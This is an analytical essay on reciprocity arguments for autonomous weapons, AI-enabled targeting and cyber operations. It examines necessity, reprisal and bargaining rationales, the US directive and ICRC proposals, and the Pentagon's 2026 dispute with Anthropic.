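# "They Do It, So We May": Reciprocity Arguments for Autonomous Weapons, AI-Enabled Targeting and Cyber Operations

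## What a reciprocity argument claims, and the terms needed to judge it

A reciprocity argument is the claim that one side may, or must, adopt a practice because its adversary uses it or is expected to. Governments argued this way about poison gas in the First World War and the bombing of cities in the Second. Politicians, officers and analysts now argue this way about autonomous weapons, AI systems that propose targets, and cyber operations.

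Suppose a state's neighbour and rival fields small armed drones that search a stretch of the front for people and attack those their software classifies as soldiers. Nobody approves the individual targets. The state's defence minister has so far refused to buy such drones because they might kill civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. Now the minister makes a reciprocity argument to parliament, saying, "They have them, so we must have them too."

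### The premises

The minister's sentence leaves out most of the argument. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The adversary does X, or will do X.
2. We have a reason not to do X.
3. The adversary's conduct removes that reason or outweighs it.
4. So we may, or must, do X.

Speakers rarely state premise 2, but they need it. A minister who saw nothing wrong with the drones could buy them on their merits, regardless of what the neighbour had. Anyone who argues "they do it, so we may" has already granted that something counts against doing it. Most of the disagreement is then about premise 3, which people fill in differently.

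Some fill it in with a claim of necessity, that without X we lose. The reason against X still holds on this version. The drones may still kill people who are surrendering, and the minister may regret it, but defeat would be worse. The claim depends on military facts, such as whether the drones really decide battles and whether a matching fleet is the best response to them. A jammer might protect the minister's soldiers better. The neighbour's conduct also matters less here than it seems to. If such drones win wars, the state had reason to want them before the neighbour bought any, and the neighbour's fleet only makes it more dangerous to go without them.

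Others appeal to a legal right created by the neighbour's breach. Here the reason against X was an obligation owed to the neighbour, much as under a contract, and the breach removes that reason entirely. This works only if the neighbour has in fact broken a rule, which is less obvious than it sounds. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to ban weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person. The Group is the forum where states discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The ICRC describes its proposed prohibitions as additional to existing law. If that is right, a state that merely owns the drones has breached nothing, although it may well breach the law by the way it uses them. Even a real breach gives the victim only limited freedom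 to respond, because a belligerent reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, is lawful only under strict conditions.

In the bargaining version, the state held back so that its neighbour would too. The neighbour did not, so the state no longer has to. Bangladesh's delegate put the general idea to the CCW experts in September 2026, saying that arms control "is a calculation of security" and rarely an act of goodwill, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate concluded that states should start negotiating soon, so this reasoning can favour restraint as easily as arming. The bargaining argument makes sense only for a state that would rather neither side had the weapon, and it holds only while the neighbour has it. If the neighbour scraps its drones, the minister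 has to be willing to scrap the state's own.

An opposing view rejects all of these. It holds that the reason not to do X is the minister's duty to the farmer in the field and the surrendering conscript. Neither of them ordered any drones, and nothing the neighbour's generals do changes what the minister owes them. On this view premise 3 is false however one fills it in, and "they do it" is a case of *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), the defence that offers someone else's offence as an excuse for one's own.

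An argument from legal right supports the conclusion "we may", and an argument from a failed bargain supports "we may, until they stop". Only an argument from necessity supports the minister's "must". A speaker who shows that the neighbour broke the law, and concludes that the state has to do the same, still needs to show that doing so is necessary.

### "They do it" and "they will do it"

The first premise can be a report of what adversaries are doing or a forecast of what they will do, and speakers switch between the two. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, did so in a single sentence in June 2026, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He said that any discussion of the Pentagon's rules must include "what the adversaries are doing", which is a report, because the United States will have to respond to capabilities that they "are going to be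 introducing to battle", which is a forecast.

*Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a longer argument of the same kind. They write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. Both statements about fielding can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something weaker than "true end-to-end autonomy". If the first is accurate, their argument rests on a forecast of what Russia will field.

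Whether the other side has already done X or is only expected to matters more for some versions of the argument than for others. A breach must have happened before it can release a state from an obligation. An argument from necessity can rest on a forecast, because weapons take years to build and a state that waits for proof may wait too long. But if the forecast is wrong, the state that acts on it becomes the first to do X. Guesswork does the most harm to bargains, because a state that quits one on suspicion gives the other side evidence that its own suspicions were right.

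### Developing, deploying and using a weapon

"Doing X" can mean developing a weapon, deploying it, or using it in a particular way. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) treats these separately. Outside a few exempt classes, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding, which the Department defines as making a weapon available for operational use. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Once a weapon is fielded, commanders decide on particular uses, under the law of war and their rules of engagement.

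An adversary's conduct may justify a response at one of these stages but not at the next. If the neighbour fields drones that hunt people, the minister has a fair reason to build a few in a laboratory, if only to learn how to blind them. Issuing them to every brigade needs further justification. And if the neighbour sends its drones into a crowded market, the state would still have to explain what it gains by doing the same. Bondar and Mande are more careful about this than many. When they argue from Russia's lead, they call for experiments in US military training and exercises. This supports developing autonomy but leaves open when to use it in battle.

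### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the trouble comes from the word "autonomous". The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version of the Department's directive used the phrase "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the removal of "human". The deletion changes little because, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Department defines an operator as a person. The wording may change, since President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

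Under the same policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

This definition covers some old and fairly uncontroversial weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, give two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026): the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch defence. Both date from the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The definition also covers the Harpy, an Israeli drone that Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).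 Operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar switches off. Some Ukrainian drones fall outside the definition or near its boundary. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes drones that can finish an attack by themselves when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre.

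Applied to these machines, and to the minister's problem, the US policy and the ICRC's proposals come out roughly like this:

| Weapon | What it attacks | 2023 US directive | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot or Close-In Weapon System in automatic mode | Incoming missiles | Autonomous; no senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship or base | Permitted, since missiles are military by nature |
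| Harpy | Any radar that matches its library | Autonomous; senior approval needed twice | Permitted within limits, for the same reason |
| Drone that finishes an attack after jamming | The object its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside the rules, since a person chose the target |
| Drone that hunts people | Anyone who fits a profile | Autonomous; senior approval needed twice, but no ban | Banned |

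Even the third row is less clear-cut than it looks. Horowitz adds that such a drone may carry a library of targets it is allowed to hit. The operator has selected the target if the drone flies on to the vehicle they picked, but the machine has selected it if the drone loses that vehicle and attacks another from the library.

States have argued over this boundary for years. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition. Sari recounts that the experts in the CCW talks dropped the word "identify" from their draft in May 2025 and restored it that December, so that the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In September 2026 delegations were still debating whether to exempt attacks on a "specific group of targets" or on a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate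 preferred the second because the first might let a machine pick individuals out of a broad category. In response, the chair recorded that the phrase meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair also recorded that the text concerns what a system can do and that its purpose is irrelevant. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. They agreed on a "working characterization" rather than a definition.

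The minister's argument is valid only if X means the same thing in the first premise and in the conclusion. "Our neighbour has autonomous weapons" is easy to prove if the term includes a ship's missile defence, but if the term also includes drones that hunt people, "so we may have autonomous weapons" would permit those too. A speaker who uses the broad term in both places can move from the first row of the table to the last without giving a reason, and may not notice.

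Confusion over terms also arises among people on the same side. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the terms of the AI company Anthropic, which had declined to let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Horowitz and Kahn think the dispute arose partly because Anthropic used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which is not the Pentagon's term. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is true of an autonomous weapon only if switching it on counts as being in the loop.

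Horowitz and Kahn recommend asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That is sensible advice for regulators, but judging a reciprocity argument takes less. It is enough to state, for both sides' weapons, what the weapon attacks, who chose the target, and over what area and for how long it runs unattended.

AI-enabled targeting, a separate practice, is the use of AI to find, rank or propose targets that people then approve or reject. US Central Command used one such system, the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn insist that these tools are not weapon systems, since a person decides on each target before any weapon is used. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count the software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a human operator, which they expect soon. Their proposal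 would bring more software under review and widen the range of foreign systems a minister could cite in a reciprocity argument. Cyber operations fall outside the US definition because the Pentagon expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities from the directive.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and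 to choose means and methods that spare civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, states these rules most fully. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to it, but most lawyers hold that the core of these rules binds every state as customary law.

These rules supply much of the content of premise 2, the reason not to do X. Sari stresses that the duty to verify applies to the particular thing under attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. When a weapon picks its own target, the weapon itself has to make that last check, after activation. By Sari's account, the ICRC takes the stricter view that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Sari thinks this is impossible, since at activation there is nothing yet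 to classify. The two positions are closer on weapons aimed at people. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and Sari accepts that proportionality requires judgements widely agreed to be beyond current systems.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms itself purely for defence makes its neighbours less safe, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. They arm in turn, which the first state takes as confirmation of its fears, and all of them end up spending more and feeling less secure, although none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Autonomous weapons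 tend to meet the second condition, since two identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to choose the target. So the minister's neighbour may have bought its drones because one of its own ministers had said "they will have them soon". However, the dilemma describes only states that would each prefer mutual restraint if they could trust it. It does not apply to a neighbour that wants the drones for a war of conquest, and the minister's restraint would not have stopped such a neighbour from buying them.

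## The case from military necessity: a state that holds back will lose

The argument from necessity starts from what a government owes its own side. More of its soldiers die if their weapons are slower or easier to jam than the enemy's. If it loses the war, it can no longer protect anyone, including the civilians it held back to protect. Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) made this case bluntly in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*. One was a serving US Army colonel, one a retired colonel, and the third a professor at the Army War College. They pictured Western governments still debating their ethical limits while Russian robots took the field, and warned of "a decisive military disadvantage". They called full autonomy "an unappealing strategy" because humans might lose control of it, but still concluded that "we deny its development at our peril".

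The US Air Force was worried enough about this to fund a study. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) asked whether rivals would accept limits like America's and, if not, whether the country's "self-restraint might put it at a disadvantage".

Anyone who argues from "they have it" to "we must have it" has to explain why a state without the weapon would lose battles. The usual explanations are speed and jamming, which justify rather different weapons.

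### Speed

To stop an incoming weapon, a defender has to detect it, identify it, decide to shoot, and leave the interceptor enough time to reach it. Better sensors and computers shorten the first two steps. A person still takes about as long as ever to decide, so the decision takes up a larger share of the remaining time as attacks get faster.

Suppose a hundred attack drones fly at a base at 40 metres per second, and radar detects them four kilometres out. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to check and approve each shot can deal with twenty, and the other eighty get through. Software that needs a tenth of a second per drone can process all hundred in ten seconds, so the limit becomes how fast the guns or lasers can fire. This is why the Patriot and the Close-In Weapon System have automatic modes.

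Brecher and colleagues extend the argument from defence to attack. They draw on the US Air Force strategist John Boyd's idea that an inferior machine can beat a better one if it decides and acts faster. On their account, a force that keeps people in the loop is in serious danger when it meets an autonomous first wave. The argument is plausible where machines fight machines, but much weaker for a drone hunting infantry, because a man in a trench can't do much with the two or three seconds a pilot takes to press a button. Speed matters against people mainly when the target is about to disappear, such as a launcher crew driving into a tunnel.

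### Jamming

Pilots steer most of the small drones in Ukraine by radio, watching through the drone's camera. The other side's electronic warfare units broadcast on the same frequencies until the link breaks, and they can jam satellite navigation too. When the link breaks, a simple drone crashes or drifts off, but one with terminal guidance software continues to the target its pilot had already picked. If the pilot hasn't yet picked a target, the drone must either abort the attack or select a target itself.

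Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described this last case in a March 2026 episode of the All-In podcast, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic*. He said Ukrainian and Russian forces use a "kill box", which a drone starts searching for its human target if it loses contact with its operators. Both armies, he said, have begun using AI for the search.

The best evidence for the jamming argument concerns navigation rather than the choice of targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian firm sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. An army at war won't give up a gain that large, and nobody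 should try to persuade it to. But a drone can get most of the gain while a person still chooses the target, so the finding supports letting machines fly themselves but is little evidence for letting them choose whom to hit.

The case for weapons that choose their own targets has to rest on drones that lose their link early and on the shortage of pilots. Steckler reports that Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day and that every unmanned system still needs at least one pilot, often a whole crew. Another article in War on the Rocks includes jamming and a shortage of human operators among its reasons for autonomy. An army that runs out of trained pilots before it runs out of drones could use the remaining drones only if they found their own targets. This is probably the strongest military argument for autonomous attack, though officials talk far more about hypersonic missiles.

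### Why a forecast can be enough

Brecher and colleagues describe the choice between human control and full autonomy as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Both sides would prefer that neither adopted full autonomy, but a side that keeps human control alone may suffer a decisive defeat, so both give up human control.

Brecher and colleagues describe what game theorists call an assurance game, which differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma. They think that neither side wants autonomy for its own sake and that fear of the other drives both. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would want autonomy for the advantage, even if it knew the other had held back. In an assurance game, the right choice depends on how likely the other side is to hold back.

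Let *p* be the probability that a state's rival holds back, *r* how much better off the state is for holding back if its rival does too, and *d* how much worse off it is for holding back if its rival doesn't. Holding back is the better bet only if *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, which means that *p* must be greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). If *d* is ten times *r*, the state needs to be about 91 percent sure that its rival will hold back. A defence minister could therefore think the neighbour will probably hold back and still have good reason to buy the weapons.

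So the argument can hold even when the enemy's behaviour is quite uncertain, but only if *d* is large. Anything that makes the weapon less decisive, or makes some other defence nearly as good, lowers the threshold. If a jammer and a few interceptors cut *d* until it equals *r*, the minister needs only to think that the enemy is more likely than not to show restraint.

Brecher and colleagues would put *p* close to zero anyway, because they think America's adversaries care about the ethics of these weapons only when it gives them an advantage. Their view deserves caution, because they also told US troops to expect battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018, and in August 2026 Steckler still found the vast majority of unmanned systems in that war "far from autonomous".

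### From Robert Work to Emil Michael

The American version of the argument began with a promise of restraint and a worry about authoritarian regimes. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, told a *Washington Post* event in 2016 that "we will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision", as the NZ Herald reported. He made an exception for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He thought authoritarian regimes might find autonomous weapons more attractive because they let a handful of leaders keep the power to act.

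Work called this a "hypothesis" in a passage that Brecher and colleagues quote. His evidence was a decades-old plan by one authoritarian state, the Soviet Union, to fully automate its system for finding and striking distant targets. But a ruler who fears disobedient officers might be just as afraid of a weapon that nobody can call back.

By 2019 Work had left office and was attacking the campaign for a ban. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, he says there is "absolutely no evidence" that a Western army would use an unsupervised weapon that picks its own targets. He argues that a broadly worded ban would stop AI that helps analysts and pilots strike more precisely, and that soldiers and civilians would die as a result. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, answered that Work had misunderstood its aim, a treaty requiring meaningful human control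 over the use of force. Work's complaint is a good one against any ban broad enough to cover AI-enabled targeting, but it doesn't apply to a ban limited to unsupervised weapons that pick their own targets.

Work was also vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commission warned that people would be unable to keep up with drone swarms, missile attacks or AI-enabled cyberattacks without AI of their own. It advised against a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. In 2016, by contrast, Work had offered American restraint whatever the country's rivals did. The commission still wanted a human commander or operator to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and it wanted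 the United States to declare that only humans may order a nuclear strike.

Five years later Michael conceded less. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he had come to see Anthropic's ethical restrictions as an irrational obstacle as the military gave drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy to compete with rivals like China that could do the same. On the podcast he also argued that China was stealing American models and would strip out their safeguards and "use them against us", so an AI company that restricted the Pentagon would leave it weaker against an enemy using that company's own models.

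US policy never contained the ban that Brecher and colleagues wanted lifted. They took the Pentagon's 2012 directive to confine full autonomy to non-lethal force, but it allowed other autonomous weapons with senior approval, as does the 2023 version. The policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much is appropriate. Since then, the pressure has been to field more of these weapons, faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. In December DefenseScoop reported on an internal Pentagon memo about a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to unite the military's drone efforts and has a target start date of 1 October 2027.

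### The same argument in Kyiv, Moscow and Beijing

Ukraine has the best claim to the necessity argument. Russia invaded, has more people to send to the front, and jams Ukrainian drones every day. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his country had no choice but to build its long-range drones. In the same speech he asked for global rules on AI in weapons, so even Ukraine did not treat necessity as a reason to give up on limits.

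Russia's version of this argument predates its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, wrote that armies might soon field fully robotic units able to fight on their own. He asked how Russia should fight a robotised enemy and what robots it would need. This is hard to fault as military planning, and Russia now faces the same pressures as Ukraine, since Ukraine jams Russian drones too. But Russia chose to invade, and the risk that a state will lose gives others a reason to accept a practice only if they have some reason to want that state not to lose.

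*China's National Defense in the New Era*, the Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers and raising military spending. It said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon and warned that China's forces lagged far behind the leading militaries and faced a widening technological gap. American officials cite Chinese drone swarms in much the same way. Both fears can be sincere, as the security dilemma would predict. An outsider who accepts Washington's argument solely on the grounds of speed and jamming must also accept it from Beijing.

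### Michael and Amodei

This argument met resistance from a supplier in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company accepted nearly every military use of its model Claude except mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use".

Michael says he spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In the first, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. This scenario concerned Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, which would put weapons in space. He then raised a drone swarm, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. He combined these two when he spoke to Pirate Wires, describing hundreds of drones descending on the base at night. He says Anthropic offered an exception each time, but he decided that exceptions were no use because "I can't predict for the next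 20 years" what the military might need. He also says that Amodei told him to call if he needed another exception, and that nobody can make such a call during an attack. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, recorded hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amodei partly accepts the necessity argument. He says he is "concerned that we may need to keep up" on fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic does not oppose them categorically. He also says that, as far as the company knows, nobody in the field had yet run into Anthropic's limits.

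His first objection is that today's AI is too unpredictable. A weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side, and he doesn't want to sell one that does. He offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but says the Pentagon wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. His second objection is about oversight. A human army contains many people who can use their common sense, and he imagines them being replaced by ten million drones under the control of one person or a small group. Someone would then have to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no".

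An enemy's drones may make the ten-million-drone fleet more necessary, as Amodei says, but they don't address this second worry, that whoever controls the fleet could misuse it. A defender of the Pentagon can answer that commanders stay accountable for what they launch, but punishing a commander afterwards doesn't replace having soldiers who can refuse the order.

Amodei then asks, if adversaries commit war crimes, "shouldn't we commit war crimes as well?" He adds at once that he isn't calling autonomous weapons war crimes, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Michael could reply that he asked only for lawful uses. The question is still a good objection to anyone who treats necessity as unlimited. Before the First World War some German jurists held that necessity in war overrides the laws of war, a doctrine known as *Kriegsraison*. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected it in 1948,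 holding that military necessity does not justify breaking positive rules. Those rules, including proportionality, already allow for military need. A state can therefore cite necessity as a reason to buy any lawful weapon, but not as an excuse for an unlawful attack.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), a month after a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

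### What Michael's scenarios support

The hypersonic missile example supports the case for autonomous missile defence. Michael gives 90 seconds as the time before the missile separates and hides its payload among decoys, and he is right that a person may be unable to react in time or to tell the payload from the decoys by eye. He sees little risk in automating the interception because it happens in space and the target is an attacking weapon. But that last point is the hardest to establish. A system that fires within 90 seconds of a launch has to tell an attack from a missile test or a satellite launch, and a mistake may start the war it was meant to prevent. People would still have to decide beforehand when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at, as they do with a Patriot battery.

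The laser over the sleeping base is an even easier case. It shoots at machines, a miss does little harm, and the arithmetic above suggests that a person approving each shot would be too slow. The Pentagon's directive already exempts roughly this kind of system from senior review, provided that an operator supervises it. The danger is to friendly aircraft. Michael mentions a Kuwaiti aircraft that hit an American one by mistake, though as an example of an error that better automation might prevent.

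A drone swarm could support either conclusion, depending on whose it is and what it attacks. An enemy swarm attacking the base is the laser case again. An American swarm sent to attack radars resembles the Harpy. If the American swarm is meant to pick out soldiers, the need to shoot down incoming drones quickly is no argument for it.

Michael's only example of machines hunting people was the kill box, which he raised to describe what Ukraine and Russia do, and he did not ask for an American one. When the hosts pressed him on full autonomy, he said the Pentagon would not consider a system ready to launch if it posed a real risk to civilians, and that "we're not even debating yet".

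So his three scenarios justify weapons that shoot down missiles and drones. To justify "all lawful use", he relies on a separate argument, that a military can't foresee its needs and can't depend on a supplier who may refuse in the middle of a battle. That is a reasonable worry for a customer, but it concerns who should set the limits. A government that won the point could still write a limit on autonomous attacks on people into its own rules. Much of the haggling over exceptions may also have come from the wording. The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" covers the missile and the laser, but a clause against weapons that choose people as targets would have needed no exception for them.

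### Copying the weapon or countering it

The best answer to an enemy's autonomous drones isn't necessarily more autonomous drones. A state whose drones are being jammed can control them by cable instead. Steckler describes a growing number of drones in Ukraine that trail a fibre-optic line back to the pilot, which leaves no radio link to jam and keeps a person in control. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone came first with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. The scoring covered things like ease of use and speed of production, so the result doesn't prove that cables beat autonomy in combat.

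Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that guiding a drone by cable limits where it can go and does not ease the shortage of pilots. A state also cannot rely on jamming an enemy's autonomous drones, because they were made autonomous to get around jamming. It has to shoot them down, and against a large swarm its interceptors will need to work at machine speed.

This supports a narrower version of the necessity argument. The minister whose neighbour buys autonomous drones that attack people does need autonomous weapons that attack drones. Those protect the minister's soldiers whether or not the state also buys drones that attack people. To justify buying that second kind, an advocate has to show that they would win battles that interceptors, artillery and piloted drones would lose, or that owning them would deter the neighbour. Brecher and colleagues do make the deterrence argument, saying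 that American possession is the most likely way to persuade others to hold back. But in the same paragraph they "fully expect" states to acquire the weapons and an arms race to follow, which would make loss of control more likely.

### Reliability

An enemy's decision to field a weapon shows that the enemy thinks it is worth having, but not that it works, much less that a copy would. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told the Big Technology Podcast that "when you release stuff that doesn't work well in the military, people die". His point was that soldiers want working weapons more than anyone else does.

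Steckler describes problems that autonomous drones still face. Vision models recognize familiar kinds of equipment fairly well, but the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A drone also has to tell a burnt-out tank from a working one and a combatant from a civilian. Models that can reason about these distinctions run too slowly on a drone's hardware and remain mostly in simulations and demonstrations. The enemy will also try to fool the models, much as US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

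The obvious reply is that soldiers make mistakes too, and a weapon only has to do better than the alternative. Michael compares this to self-driving cars. Steckler grants that for a nation fighting for its life, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. This is true, but whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on who suffers from the errors. If an interceptor fails one time in five, most of the harm falls on the army that bought it, which can decide that the four hits are worth the miss. If a drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier one time in five, the farmer is the one harmed, and the army's need to win doesn't make the drone any better at telling them apart. Michael makes a similar distinction when he says the Pentagon would take less risk in a densely populated area.

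### Industrial limits

The necessity argument also assumes that scruples are what hold a state back. Steckler finds many other constraints on the United States. Chinese companies make 90 percent of the drones on the American commercial market, and the country depends on China for batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer told a reporter that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". The Replicator Initiative, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades at roughly $100,000 apiece, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed contracting rules and the way the services chose the aircraft.

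If that is the bottleneck, relaxing the rules on target selection would gain the Pentagon very little, because it still could not build the fleet it would be allowed to field.

Steckler also gives the best answer for the necessity side. A total war with China would remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but factories, parts and training would still take years, and by then it may be too late. A state that expects to need autonomous drones therefore has to start well before it is sure it will need them. This is a strong argument for building motors and batteries at home, training pilots, and developing and testing autonomy, but not for skipping the tests. The Switchblade reached Ukraine after limited initial testing and did badly against jamming, and Steckler warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could make soldiers unwilling to use autonomous weapons at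 all.

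## The case from law: an enemy's breach gives a right to respond

The legal argument is that because the enemy broke the laws of war first, a state may carry out a belligerent reprisal, a response that would otherwise be illegal. A state can make this argument even when it is winning the war. Reprisals were once a main means of enforcing the laws of war, but treaties have greatly restricted them. When a state wants to answer autonomous weapons with its own, usually either the response is already legal without a right of reprisal, or treaties now prohibit the reprisal.

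### Enforcing a law without police

If an army shells another country's towns, no police force can arrest the gunners. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or its allies, and international courts try only a few individuals, usually years later. *Legal Regulation of Belligerent Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2012) acknowledges that this body of law hardly provides adequate means of enforcement, and says reprisals were historically a "potent sanction". The victim therefore has to punish a violation if nobody else will.

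The argument is strongest as a defense of threatening reprisals, which its supporters can sincerely hope never to see carried out. If each side knows that shelling the other's towns will lead to its own being shelled, neither has much to gain by starting, and both have a reason to keep their gunners under control. Abraham Sofaer, the US State Department's legal adviser, argued along these lines in 1987 against Additional Protocol I's ban on reprisals against civilians. He accepted that the United States might decide, for humanitarian reasons, not to carry out a particular reprisal, but he thought that formally giving up the option would remove a deterrent that protected civilians on all sides.

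Abraham Lincoln threatened reprisals in July 1863, when Confederate forces were killing or enslaving captured Union soldiers. He ordered that a Confederate soldier be executed for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, and that a Confederate prisoner be put to hard labour for every one enslaved. Lincoln had no court to complain to, but the prisoners he threatened to execute had not necessarily killed or enslaved anyone.

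The main moral objection to reprisals is that they tend to fall on people who did nothing wrong. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, adds the practical objection that they tend to produce a cycle of further breaches. Even the Pentagon's law of war manual, which defends the right, accepts that reprisals are unlikely to be effective. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood doubts that governments could stick to a ban while an enemy was attacking their own civilians, and calls it a moral stance "which public opinion will not sustain". Moir replies that speculation about public anger is no basis for developing the law. That answers Greenwood on the law, but he might still be right about how governments would behave.

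### The conditions for a reprisal

The ICRC's study of customary law has four rules on reprisals, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Reprisals* reproduces. Rule 145 covers wars between states and subjects reprisals to "stringent conditions" where international law doesn't prohibit them. Rules 146 and 147 forbid reprisals against people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and against cultural property. Rule 148 gives the parties to a civil war no right of reprisal. Moir lists seven conditions on reprisals, and the Pentagon's manual lists much the same ones.

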